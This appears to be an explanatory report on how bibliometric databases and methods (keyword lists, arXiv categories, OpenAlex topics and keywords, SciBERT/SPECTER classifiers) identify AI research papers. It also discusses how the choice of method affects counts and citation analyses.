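# Identifying AI research papers and measuring their impact with citations and embeddings

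## What the databases contain and why AI papers are counted

Bibliometrics is the study of research through its publications, including how many there are, who wrote them and which earlier works they cite. It relies on bibliographic databases, which list papers with their titles, abstracts, authors, affiliations (the institutions where the authors work) and references. The largest now hold several hundred million items. None reliably labels AI papers, so anyone who wants to count them or estimate their influence must first decide which papers qualify. In this report, an "AI paper" means a paper that a particular method labels as related to AI, so the set of AI papers depends on the method used.

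Much of the demand for these figures comes from governments, which compare countries by the number of AI papers they produce. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have made such counts, and Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, point out that the definition used for a count affects the policy recommendations based on it. Researchers who study science use the same data to see how AI methods spread through other disciplines. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) tracks the share of papers and researchers that adopt AI, and shows exponential growth over several decades. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, the share kept growing at its old rate for a while and then sped up, which is consistent with the time that research and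 peer review take. Forecasters of AI progress want to measure how much research effort goes into AI, and paper counts are one of the few data series that go back decades, though they miss research that companies don't publish.

### From preprint to database record

In June 2019, Clark, Khandelwal and two colleagues posted *What Does BERT Look at?* on arXiv, an open repository of preprints (papers released without waiting for peer review). The paper examined BERT, a language model from Google, and found that some of its components track grammar, for instance by linking a verb to its direct object. That August it came out again in the proceedings of a workshop in Florence, on pages 276 to 286, with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a document.

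The computer science bibliography dblp has two records for the same paper by Clark and colleagues, one for the preprint and one for the workshop version, whose titles differ by a capital letter. A database that aims for one record per paper has to merge such duplicates. Semantic Scholar, a free database from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a trained model, which Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*. The system first groups papers with similar titles. The model then scores each pair in a group on how well their titles, abstracts, author names and venues match.

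Other databases often fail to merge records of the same paper. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that OpenAlex, the largest free database, had two unconnected records for one article in *Nature*, one with 3,729 citations and the other with 66,550. Dates can also be wrong. The search site Scinapse, which credits Clark and colleagues with 1,113 citations, gives their publication date as 1 January 2019, five months before the preprint, presumably because it had only the year. Such errors make monthly counts inaccurate but don't affect yearly ones.

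Publishers supply most of the data in a record through Crossref, the non-profit organisation where they register DOIs. Records nearly always include titles and author names, but many lack abstracts. Several large publishers, including Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE, deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 and 2024, and in November 2025 Borrego and Urbano found no abstract in 40% of OpenAlex's core records. These gaps make AI papers harder to identify, because most identification methods use the abstract and IEEE publishes many conferences on robotics and computer vision.

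Analysts use affiliations to identify which country a paper came from. According to a 2024 study cited by Borrego and Urbano, more than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of their affiliations, and the gaps are worst in older papers and in the social sciences and humanities. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes records that list authors but no institution.

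A record may also have field labels, which are subject categories. On arXiv, authors choose them from 40 computer science subfields, and volunteer editors check the choice. OpenAlex assigns topics by algorithm, using the title, abstract, source and references. Semantic Scholar sorts papers into 23 broad fields, and the closest to AI is computer science. In January 2023, 60 million of its 205 million papers had no field label.

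References turn into citation links. Each link joins a citing paper to a cited one, and a paper's citation count is the number of links that point to its record. Semantic Scholar extracts the bibliography from the PDF and looks for matching titles and authors. OpenAlex keeps a reference only if it also indexes the cited work, whereas Web of Science, a commercial database, stores the rest as secondary entries. The difference is large. For 16.8 million recent papers that both databases cover, OpenAlex had 586 million references and Web of Science 725 million. (OpenAlex has since rebuilt its software, and Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found more references in the new version.)

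A bad match can make a database miss most of a paper's citations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and nearly all later language models. The paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and has no DOI. In December 2025, Srivatsa asked other OpenAlex users, in *Older works referencing newer works*, why an article from 2020 seemed to cite a paper from 2025. They traced the fault to a Chinese preprint server, which had registered eight DOIs for copies of the transformer paper and entered the upload date as the publication date. OpenAlex had attached one of these DOIs to the original paper. Its record showed fewer than 7,000 citations, while Google Scholar showed more than 200,000. A ranking of AI papers by OpenAlex citations that month would have placed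 the transformer paper far too low and dated it to 2025 instead of 2017.

### How the databases differ

OpenAlex now gives its size as half a billion works, up from 477 million in January 2026. It had just added 192 million of those 477 million from institutional repositories and from DataCite, which registers DOIs for datasets and similar material (OpenAlex, 2026). The new records have poorer metadata, and even the older core includes 1.7 million library guides. The size of a database is therefore a poor measure of how much research it contains, and a jump in size may not mean that scientists are writing more.

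Web of Science, by contrast, has editors who choose which journals, conferences and books to admit, and libraries pay for access. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* has more than 101 million records, from over 22,000 journals as well as conferences and books. Since late 2025 the platform has also offered a separate collection of more than 32 million publications from outside that core (KTU Library, *Research Commons*, 2026). Dimensions, from the company Digital Science, lies between the two in size. *Digital Science announces Dimensions Research Strategy* (Ellis, 2026) lists over 165 million publications for Dimensions and its sister service Altmetric together. Dimensions is particularly good at connecting papers to grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents. Semantic Scholar has grown slightly since 2023, to 214 million papers and 2.49 billion citations (*Semantic Scholar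 API*).

arXiv is much smaller and a different sort of thing, a store of full texts with no citation index of its own. Its *Monthly Submissions* page counted 2,983,243 articles on 12 March 2026, and the total has since passed three million. Physics, mathematics and computer science dominate. The computer science listing for a single month, *Authors and titles for December 2025*, ran to 12,036 entries.

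The choice of database hardly matters for papers in top-tier journals. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) compares OpenAlex with Scopus, Elsevier's commercial database, for these journals. In computer science, the two counts were within 10% of each other for 74% of the 90 institutions, and the OpenAlex total was 2.4% lower. But AI researchers publish heavily at conferences and as preprints, where coverage is less even. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, chose OpenAlex largely because it covers conference proceedings better than Web of Science and Scopus. They excluded preprints, saying that databases often have incomplete references and citations for them.

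Comparisons between countries are especially sensitive to which papers a database covers. Schoeberl and colleagues described three collections: arXiv, papers from top AI conferences since 2010, and a merged corpus. CSET built the merged corpus by combining Dimensions, Web of Science, arXiv, a large Chinese database and two other sources. From it, Schoeberl and colleagues kept papers from 2010 onwards with at least one citation link.

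| | arXiv | Top AI conferences | CSET merged corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,451,888 | 88,305 | 72,584,078 |
| Text in English | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| Text in Chinese | 2% | 1% | 21% |
| Author in the United States | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| Author in China | 9% | 25% | 39% |
| Author in the European Union | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Country unknown | 35% | 13% | 23% |

In arXiv, papers with an American author outnumber papers with a Chinese author by almost three to one, but in the merged corpus the ratio is one to three. Some of that gap probably reflects subject matter, because arXiv holds mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, while the merged corpus covers far more fields. Some may also arise because a third of arXiv papers have no known country. Even so, the choice of database partly determines which country appears to be ahead.

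### Precision, recall and embeddings

Suppose a collection of 1,000 papers contains 100 real AI papers. A method labels 120 papers as AI, and 80 of those labels are right. Precision is the share of labelled papers that really are AI papers, here 80/120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real AI papers that the method finds, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

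The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which stops a method from scoring well by labelling every paper as AI. If a method did that for all 1,000 papers, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is 18%.

Database searches have the same two kinds of error. When a French librarian searched OpenAlex for the papers of one engineering school, École des Ponts, the search found 93% of the school's known output (the recall), but 24% of the results belonged to other institutions, which gives a precision of 76% and an F1 of about 84%. The two errors can also cancel out in a total. If there are 100 AI papers, a method that misses 20 of them and wrongly adds 20 others gets the total right, but a fifth of its list is wrong. This may be tolerable for a count, but it is much less so for a study of which papers get cited or who wrote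 them.

Some methods compare whole texts instead of looking for particular words. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts in such a way that related texts lie close together. Two numbers per paper are enough to show the idea. Let paper A have the embedding (3, 4), paper B (4, 3) and paper C (4, −3). Seen as arrows from the origin, all three have length 5, and A and B point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity puts a number on this. Multiply the matching coordinates, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

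- A and B: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- A and C: (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so a paper at (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with A. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and usually nobody can say what any one of them represents. Semantic Scholar publishes embeddings that it computes from titles and abstracts with SPECTER, a model trained on citation links to recognize related papers. If the abstract is missing, the embedding is computed from the title alone.

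### Where AI begins and ends

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing which papers are really about AI. This is hard, partly because the vocabulary keeps changing. The abstract of the BERT paper contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning", but it does contain "neural networks", "NLP" and "attention heads", the last of which would have meant nothing to an AI researcher in 2012. Terms can also come and go within a couple of years. According to the blog Shape of Code, "large language model" peaked in paper titles around the end of 2024, and "LLM" may have peaked a year later. Someone compiling a list of search terms in 2019 would have had little reason to include either.

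The other difficulty is that papers relate to AI in different ways. An AI-developing paper contributes to AI methods, as the transformer paper did. An AI-using paper applies AI to a question in another field, for example by running an existing image model on medical scans. Other papers, such as literature reviews and opinion pieces, only discuss AI. A mention or a citation isn't enough to tell which kind a paper is. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, therefore distinguishes between papers that only cite a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), papers that use one, and papers that customise one with further training.

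Ding and colleagues sort papers into four types. Foundational papers develop new AI methods, adaptation papers modify a model for a problem in another domain, tool papers apply an existing model as it is, and discussion papers mention AI without using it. The team dropped the discussion papers and kept 697,551 others, of which about 9% were foundational, 41% adaptation and 50% tool.

Adaptation papers are hard to classify. A chemist who redesigns a neural network to predict how molecules behave has done some AI research and some chemistry. AI-developing papers make up half of the sample if adaptation papers are included, and less than a tenth if they are not. The foundational share is probably too low in any case, because Ding and colleagues excluded preprints and required a DOI, which papers in the NeurIPS proceedings can lack. Even so, a forecaster who measured AI research effort by counting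 every paper in this sample would count about eleven papers for every one whose main purpose was to develop new AI methods.

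## Finding AI papers by keywords and field labels

The simplest way to find AI papers is to search titles and abstracts for terms that AI researchers use. CSET analysts counted a paper as an AI paper if its title or abstract contained at least one of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, which Schoeberl and colleagues print in full. The terms include names for the whole field ("artificial intelligence", "machine learning"), techniques ("support vector machine"), tasks ("speech recognition") and applications ("self driving car*"). The asterisk stands for any ending, so "recommend* system*" matches both "recommender system" and "recommendation systems".

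CSET drew up the list in 2019 and 2020. The analysts started with a few obvious terms, searched for papers that contained them, and noted which other terms appeared in the same papers. They then looked at how authors used each new term, kept those that tended to appear in relevant papers, and searched again. They worked separately in each language, so the Chinese list isn't a translation of the English one. The Chinese list has four terms for face recognition and two for deep learning, presumably because Chinese authors write these in several ways.

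Some of the English terms have other meanings outside AI. Psychologists study "associative learning" in animals, and neuroscientists test "spatial learning" by putting rats in mazes. "Hierarchical model" is a standard term in statistics. Running the list on a database that covers biology and medicine will return some papers unrelated to AI.

The list is also out of date. It contains "restricted Boltzmann machine", a kind of neural network that few researchers use now, but not "transformer", "language model" or even "NLP". A recent abstract about a large language model may contain none of the listed terms, because its readers already know that the model is a neural network. If a growing share of AI papers use none of the listed terms, a fixed list will make the field appear to grow more slowly than it does. Replacing the old terms with new ones would cause the opposite problem, because the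 search would miss older papers. CSET tried two easier ways of keeping the list up to date, but the original terms did better in its tests.

### Using embeddings to extend a list

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) wanted to find every paper that engages with AI in any way, including philosophical essays about it. They used software to suggest search terms, which experts then checked. They began with a short "seed list" of terms such as "artificial intelligence", "deep neural network" and "machine learning". They then downloaded all the arXiv papers in four AI-related categories and ran the word2vec algorithm on the text. Word2vec gives each word an embedding based on the words that tend to appear around it, so words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

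For each seed term, the team took the 10 terms with the highest cosine similarity and added them to the list. AI researchers at the University of Chicago, Harvard and Argonne National Laboratory then removed terms that could produce false matches and added others they considered unmistakable. The team repeated both steps twice more.

Checking matters because the list can grow very fast. If every term adds 10 new ones, each round multiplies the list by 11, and three seed terms become 33, then 363, then 3,993. The real numbers would be lower, since related terms share many neighbours, but errors would still build up because a bad term that isn't removed in one round adds its own neighbours in the next.

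The experts were looking for terms specific to AI, so the team left out "ML" and "convolutional", which have other meanings. "ML" is a common abbreviation for machine learning, but it can also mean millilitre. The team had stripped digits from the abstracts before searching them, so "5 mL" in a chemistry paper would have become "mL". "Convolutional" describes a type of neural network widely used on images, but mathematicians and statisticians use the word for an operation on functions that need not involve AI. Leaving out such terms improves precision but lowers recall, because a paper that says only "ML" or "a convolutional model" no longer matches.

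Duede and colleagues designed their list to find present-day AI, which is based mainly on neural networks, rather than the rule-based systems that dominated the field until the 1980s. CSET's list includes "knowledge based system*" and "knowledge representation", so it should find more of that older work. Missing abstracts limit both methods. Duede and colleagues searched only abstracts, and fewer than half of the 213.6 million Semantic Scholar records they downloaded had one. Their article doesn't print the final list, so it is hard to check why a particular paper counted as AI.

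### Labels from authors and conferences

Authors usually know whether their own paper is about AI, and on arXiv they have to choose at least one category for it. These categories partly solve the problem of keyword lists going out of date. When papers on large language models began to appear, authors could file them under an existing category without anyone having to revise a list of terms.

An analyst still has to decide which categories count as AI. The one called "Artificial Intelligence", cs.AI, isn't enough. arXiv defines it as all of AI *except* vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, each of which has its own category. A person who downloaded only cs.AI would miss every machine learning paper whose authors hadn't also chosen that label. CSET and Duede's team both combined several categories, but they chose different ones:

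| Category | Subject | CSET | Duede's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| cs.LG | Machine learning | Yes | Yes |
| cs.CL | Language | Yes | No |
| cs.CV | Computer vision | Yes | No |
| cs.RO | Robotics | Yes | No |
| cs.MA | Multiagent systems | Yes | No |
| cs.NE | Neural and evolutionary computing | No | Yes |
| stat.ML | Machine learning, within statistics | No | Yes |

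CSET used its six categories to decide which arXiv papers are AI papers, while Duede's team only needed a large body of AI text to learn vocabulary from. CSET left out cs.NE because papers in overlapping categories like it often had one of the six labels as well. But CSET's rule excludes papers filed only under stat.ML, even though that is a machine learning category.

arXiv labels cover only papers posted to arXiv, and a hospital team that publishes in a medical journal may never post a preprint there. arXiv also has little AI research from before about 2010, so its labels can't support a long historical series.

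Acceptance at an AI conference is another kind of human label, since reviewers decide which papers belong. CSET's list has 13 conferences, taken from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments. The list covers general AI (AAAI and IJCAI), machine learning (NeurIPS and ICML), computer vision (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV), language (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), data mining (KDD), information retrieval (SIGIR) and the web (the World Wide Web conference).

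Other experts would choose different conferences. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks attendance at 16 conferences, only seven of which are on CSET's list. The other nine include two robotics conferences (ICRA and IROS) and ICLR, which specialises in neural networks. ICLR drew 11,000 people in 2025, more than any other conference in the report except NeurIPS, so a list without it misses much central AI research.

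A conference can also accept papers that aren't about AI. In 2013 the World Wide Web conference published a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. Counting every paper from the 13 conferences as an AI paper would include that study. This is less of a problem for ICML than for the Web conference, which covers a much broader range of topics.

### Microsoft's fields of study

Most papers have no arXiv category and did not appear at an AI conference, so databases assign field labels by algorithm. Some databases use an existing scheme. Dimensions, for example, labels papers with codes from the Australian and New Zealand research classification, and *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) selects papers with code 4602, "Artificial Intelligence". The most influential scheme that a database built for itself came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a free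 database that Microsoft closed in 2021.

*A Web-scale system for scientific knowledge exploration* (2018) divides Microsoft's method into three parts: finding concepts, attaching them to papers and arranging them in a hierarchy. According to *Learning to Rank with Small Set of Ground Truth Data* (2022), Microsoft collected candidate concepts from Wikipedia and existing classifications, used the links between them to filter out non-academic ones, and had people inspect the results. The software then attached concepts to papers, each with a confidence score. The hierarchy connects 19 broad fields to narrower ones. One of the 19 is computer science, which has 34 subfields, including artificial intelligence and machine learning.

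When Microsoft closed the database, CSET built its own version of the labelling. As Schoeberl and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each field from text that describes it, drawn from Wikipedia articles and the academic sources that they cite.
2. Compute an embedding for the paper.
3. Score each field by how close its embedding is to the paper's.
4. Rank the subfields by score, and count the paper as an AI paper if artificial intelligence or machine learning is in the top three.

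The last step counts a paper as AI if AI is among its three highest-scoring subfields, regardless of the score itself. It can therefore exclude a paper with a high AI score and include one with a low score. The labels are still useful for studying papers that use AI, because each paper gets scores for many fields and an analyst can search for papers that rank highly in both AI and biology.

The method needs English text. For papers in other languages, CSET averages the field scores of the papers they cite or that cite them, but this works for only about one in five, and the rest get no field label.

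Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex had both relied on Microsoft's labels and had to replace them. According to Kinney and colleagues, Semantic Scholar's team labelled some journals and conferences by hand, gave each paper in them the label of its venue, and trained a classifier on those papers. The classifier's labels are too broad to pick out AI papers. OpenAlex trained a classifier on Microsoft's old data to keep producing the same kind of labels, which it called concepts. A work that matched a narrow concept also received the broader ones above it. This gave searches by concept high recall but low precision, so they returned many works that were hardly about the subject. OpenAlex no longer maintains the concepts.

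### OpenAlex topics

OpenAlex replaced concepts with topics, and its help page *Topics* explains how it made them. An algorithm grouped works into clusters by their citations to each other, because works that often cite each other tend to come from the same research community. A language model then wrote a name, such as "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Education", and a description for each cluster. OpenAlex used Scopus's subject categories to place each of the 4,516 topics in one of 252 subfields. The subfields belong to 26 fields, and the fields to four domains.

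Each work gets up to three topics. The most likely one is its primary topic, which determines the work's subfield. A paper that applies AI to medicine therefore has either an AI subfield or a medical one, but not both, so searching by primary topic will miss some of these papers. Searching all three topics will find more of them, but also more papers that only touch on AI.

In October 2026 OpenAlex kept its topics but changed how it assigns works to them. The old classifier used a work's title, abstract, citations and journal to predict which citation cluster it belonged to. The new classifier is Qwen3-8B, a language model that OpenAlex trained on 2 million works labelled by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It uses the title, abstract and source name, but not citations, so new papers are no harder to classify than old ones.

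In a test on random works, the new primary topic agreed with the choice of two AI judges 82% of the time, compared with 25% for the old one. OpenAlex points out that the test favours the new classifier, because the judges saw only the title and abstract. A fairer comparison uses arXiv papers, whose authors choose a category when they submit. The new classifier gets the broad field right for 83% of these papers, compared with 75% for the old one.

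If AI papers were counted by OpenAlex topic before October 2026, the count isn't comparable with later ones, even for the same publication years, because a paper may have moved into or out of the AI subfield without any change to its text. OpenAlex offers a frozen copy of the old labels from 5 October for reproducing earlier counts.

Missing labels can also distort a trend. Augustyn (2026), in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, found that about 27% of the documents in OpenAlex's February 2026 release had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. According to another user, the gap began in October 2025, reached more than 80% of works in November and closed by January. A chart of AI papers made from that release would have shown a false, sharp fall at the end of 2025.

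### OpenAlex's new keywords

OpenAlex also attaches keywords to each work as labels. A paper can have a keyword that appears nowhere in its title or abstract, whereas CSET's keywords are phrases to search for in a text. *Unpacking OpenAlex topics classification* (2024) describes about 26,000 OpenAlex keywords, which were then the lowest level of the topic hierarchy.

Under this system, a work's keywords depended on its topics. According to an August 2026 version of OpenAlex's *Keywords*, the software gathered up to 30 candidates from the work's topics, compared each candidate's embedding with that of the title and abstract, and kept up to five that were similar enough. If the topics were wrong, there might be no suitable candidates.

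"Deep learning", a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, is one of the best-known papers in AI, but its old keywords were "Representation (politics)" and "Layer (electronics)". In the review, "representation" refers to how a neural network represents data, and "layer" refers to a layer of the network. A search for AI papers that relied on these keywords would have missed it.

In October 2026, OpenAlex replaced all its work keywords. *OpenAlex keywords are finally good* (Jason, 2026) lists the new ones for the 2015 review as "backpropagation", "convolutional neural networks" and "recurrent neural networks", all of which are correct. OpenAlex also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rate each keyword on 400 random works. The model rated 91% of the new keywords as accurate, compared with 44% of the old ones. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many suitable keywords are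 missing.

The improvement was largest for works in other languages, where accuracy rose from 19% to 84%. Chinese papers used to have 16% as many keywords per paper as English ones, and now have 74% as many. This makes the keywords much more useful for comparing countries, though Chinese papers are still at a disadvantage.

OpenAlex's new keywords are separate from its topics. One keyword can relate to several topics, and a paper can have the keyword "machine learning" and a primary topic in medicine. The current version of OpenAlex's *Keywords* describes a small language model that writes keywords directly from the title, abstract and venue. OpenAlex trained it to imitate Claude Opus 5.5 on about a million works. The software then merges synonyms and spelling variants into a vocabulary of about 1.9 million keywords.

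Such labels can find many papers that a text search misses. In Jason's example, a search for the phrase "antimicrobial resistance" finds 118,099 works, and the matching keyword adds another 122,550. The AI judge rated 81% of the added works (about 99,000) relevant. The text search missed some of these because they use other terms, such as "antibiotic resistance", and others because they have no abstract to search. AI papers also vary in their terms and sometimes lack abstracts, but there is no equivalent figure for them. New techniques take time to get a keyword, because a keyword enters the vocabulary only once it describes at least 100 works.

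### The classifier behind the AI Index

The AI Index takes its papers from OpenAlex but identifies the AI papers with the CSO Classifier instead of OpenAlex's labels. The classifier labels computer science papers with topics from an ontology, a structured list of 15,000 topics and 166,000 relationships between them. According to Stanford HAI, it works on metadata such as the title and abstract and has three parts.

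The first part searches the text for exact matches to topic names. The second uses word embeddings to find related topics whose names don't appear in the text. The third removes topics that don't fit with the others and adds broader ones from the ontology. If a paper mentions only "convolutional neural networks", for example, the third part could add "neural networks" and then "machine learning". This is an advantage over CSET's list, which needs a separate entry for each specific term that might appear without a general one. People still have to keep the ontology current, and version 3.3 added areas such as large language models and prompt engineering.

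### One abstract, several verdicts

Consider an invented paper with the title "Finding lung nodules on chest X-rays with a vision transformer" and this abstract:

> Radiologists miss some lung nodules on chest X-rays, which delays treatment. We fine-tuned a vision transformer on 40,000 X-rays from two hospitals and compared it with twelve radiologists on 500 new cases. The model found 91% of the nodules and the radiologists found 84%.

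Suppose a paper that uses a vision transformer, a transformer that works on images, appears in a radiology journal and on arXiv, with cs.CV as its only arXiv category. The paper uses AI, so a study of AI in medicine should include it, but a count of research on AI methods might reasonably leave it out. The verdicts below are based on each method's published rules, not on running its software.

| Method | AI paper? | Reason |
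|---|---|---|
| CSET's keyword list | No | None of the terms appears |
| Duede and colleagues' keyword list | Uncertain | Depends on whether "vision transformer" is on it |
| CSET's six arXiv categories | Yes | cs.CV is one of them |
| cs.AI alone | No | The authors chose only cs.CV |
| CSET's conference list | No | The paper is in a journal |
| Fields of study, top three | Uncertain | Medical subfields may rank above AI |
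| OpenAlex primary topic | Uncertain | The topic may belong to a medical subfield |
| OpenAlex keywords | Probably, with the right search | A search for "vision transformers" should find it, but "machine learning" may not |
| CSO Classifier | Probably | It can add broader AI topics |

Even if the CSO Classifier recognises the paper, it may not enter the AI Index's main count, which covers AI publications within computer science.

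The two keyword searches are sensitive to wording, even when the research is the same. Both teams started from the term "machine learning", so both searches would have found the paper if it had used the phrase "a machine learning model" instead of "a vision transformer".

If only a paper's three highest-scoring fields of study are used, its score for another field can determine whether it counts as AI. Suppose a paper scores 0.71 for radiology, 0.66 for nuclear medicine, 0.62 for computer vision and 0.60 for artificial intelligence, with machine learning further down. AI comes fourth, so the paper doesn't count. If it scored 0.59 for nuclear medicine, AI would come third and the paper would count, with the same AI score.

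## Finding AI papers with trained classifiers and embeddings

A trained classifier learns to identify AI papers from labelled examples instead of a fixed list of keywords. Its developers collect papers labelled as AI or not AI, and software adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then recognise a new AI paper by its resemblance to the AI papers in the training data, even if the abstract contains none of the usual keywords.

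Most of these classifiers start from BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, or from SciBERT, a version trained on the full text of 1.14 million papers from Semantic Scholar. Both already capture much about language, so they need fewer labelled examples than a model trained from scratch.

### How SPECTER turns a paper into a vector

SciBERT handles scientific sentences well but represents whole papers poorly. It was trained to fill in missing words using the text around them, and Cohan, Feldman and colleagues explain in *SPECTER* (2020) that this training gives a model no information about which papers are related. They therefore trained SciBERT further on citations, since a paper is usually related to the papers it cites.

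To embed a paper, SPECTER joins the title and abstract, places a marker at the start and passes the text through the transformer. Each layer updates the vectors for the marker and every word using information from the rest of the text. The marker's final vector is the paper's embedding.

Training uses three papers at a time: a query paper, a paper that it cites and a paper that it doesn't cite. The model's error on each triplet, called the loss, is

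loss = max(0, d(query, cited) − d(query, uncited) + margin)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and Cohan and colleagues set the margin to 1. Suppose the query paper is at (1, 1), the cited paper at (4, 5) and the uncited paper at (1, 4). The cited paper is 5 units away and the uncited one 3, so the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. If the distances become 2 and 2.5, the cited paper is closer, but the loss is still 0.5 because the gap is smaller than the margin. At distances of 1 and 4, the loss is max(0, −2) = 0, and the triplet no longer changes the model.

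A randomly chosen paper that the query doesn't cite is often too easy to tell apart from a cited one. For about two in five triplets, SPECTER instead uses a paper that one of the query's references cites but the query doesn't. Such papers tend to be loosely related to the query, so the model has to learn finer distinctions. The full training set had about 684,000 triplets from 146,000 query papers. Once trained, SPECTER needs only a title and abstract, so it can embed a paper that nobody has cited yet.

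*SciRepEval* (2022) introduced SPECTER2, a successor to SPECTER with add-on modules for classification, search and other tasks. According to *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025), about 70% of SPECTER's training data came from computer science and biomedicine, while SPECTER2 was trained on six million triplets across 23 fields.

The citation training helps more on some tasks than on others. *SemCSE* (2025) reports that SciBERT had an F1 of 80.0 (out of 100) at sorting medical papers by disease, compared with 87.8 for SPECTER and 89.0 for the basic SPECTER2 model. The three were much closer at sorting papers into Microsoft's broad fields, with scores of 79.5, 79.8 and 81.0.

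### Learning a definition from arXiv

Identifying AI papers from embeddings also requires labels, and experts disagree about them. When the publisher Elsevier prepared a study of AI research, its staff collected 800,000 candidate terms and cut them to 797, but outside experts couldn't agree on a set that represented the field. Dunham, Melot and Murdick, who recount this in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), avoided the problem by using the categories that arXiv authors had chosen for their papers.

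Dunham and colleagues count a paper as AI if it is in at least one of CSET's six categories, and they use every other arXiv paper as a negative example. Papers filed under stat.ML also count, because arXiv automatically cross-posts them to cs.LG, which is one of the six. Of the 1,060,321 papers submitted from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 were AI papers by this rule. The team used 80% of the papers to train a classifier on SciBERT's embeddings, leaving SciBERT unchanged. On papers held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%.

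The team also trained classifiers for single categories. The classifiers for language (an F1 of 0.86) and computer vision (0.84) did well, but the one for machine learning found fewer than half of the papers in its category. cs.AI was even harder to classify. More than half of its papers are cross-posted from other categories, and it covers subjects as different as theorem proving and planning, so its papers may have too little in common for a classifier to recognize.

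Schoeberl and colleagues describe the next version, in which CSET replaced SciBERT with SPECTER and trained on a newer, larger arXiv collection. Precision rose to 89% and recall to 87%, which raised the F1 from 0.84 to 0.88. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) compared the two models using a sample of the newer data and reported an F1 of 0.87 for SciBERT and 0.88 for SPECTER, so most of the improvement presumably came from the data rather than the change of model.

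These scores apply to arXiv, where about 16% of the test papers were AI papers. AI is much rarer in the literature as a whole, and this lowers precision because there are more unrelated papers to mislabel. The test scores imply that the classifier wrongly labels about 2% of non-AI papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues cite an estimate that AI papers make up about 3.8% of all scientific literature. Here is what the same error rates would mean for a million papers with that share:

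| | arXiv test set | One million papers, 3.8% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real AI papers | 37,136 | 38,000 |
| AI papers found | 32,300 | 33,100 |
| Other papers wrongly labelled | 4,000 | 19,500 |
| Precision | 89% | 63% |

The true precision may well be higher than 63%, because arXiv is full of mathematics and statistics that resemble AI research, and a paper on nursing or medieval history should be easier to reject. This is hard to check because most of the literature has no expert labels. When Dunham and colleagues applied their classifiers to Web of Science, they had to look for indirect evidence. One of the models labelled 96% of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research* as relevant, and 87% of those in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. These results are reassuring about recall, but they don't measure false matches in other journals.

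CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now runs such classifiers on a corpus of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* describes separate SPECTER models for AI, vision, language, robotics and cybersecurity. Papers labeled as vision, language or robotics are automatically labeled as AI too. The models cover only papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. CSET publishes the results for OpenAlex papers, so other researchers can use the labels without running the models.

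### From AI venues to natural science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, studies a different set of papers, those that use AI in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. No large labelled collection of such papers existed, so the team built one in two stages.

They began with eight AI journals and conferences, including ICML, ICLR and *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The positive examples were the 26,165 papers from these venues that OpenAlex also assigns to one of the six sciences. For negative examples, they used a random 1% of the remaining papers in the six sciences. These labels are rough, because the negatives could include a paper in a chemistry journal that uses AI.

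The team then ran the trained model on OpenAlex and averaged its scores for each venue. A venue now counted as an AI venue if its average was above 80% and it had more than 100 papers, or if its name contained "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The team retrained the model on the resulting 31,311 positive examples, which came from a wider range of venues.

The new labels are probably better, but they aren't independent of the old ones. If the first-stage model consistently overrated some kind of paper, venues full of such papers could have entered the second stage's training data. The negative examples also still included some AI papers. The final model labelled 0.75% of all papers in the six sciences as AI, which suggests that about 1,700 of the 231,258 negative examples were AI papers.

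Hao and colleagues trained one BERT model on titles and another on abstracts. Each produces a score for "AI" and a score for "not AI" and converts them into a probability. Scores of 1.2 and −0.8, for example, give

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^−0.8) = 0.88

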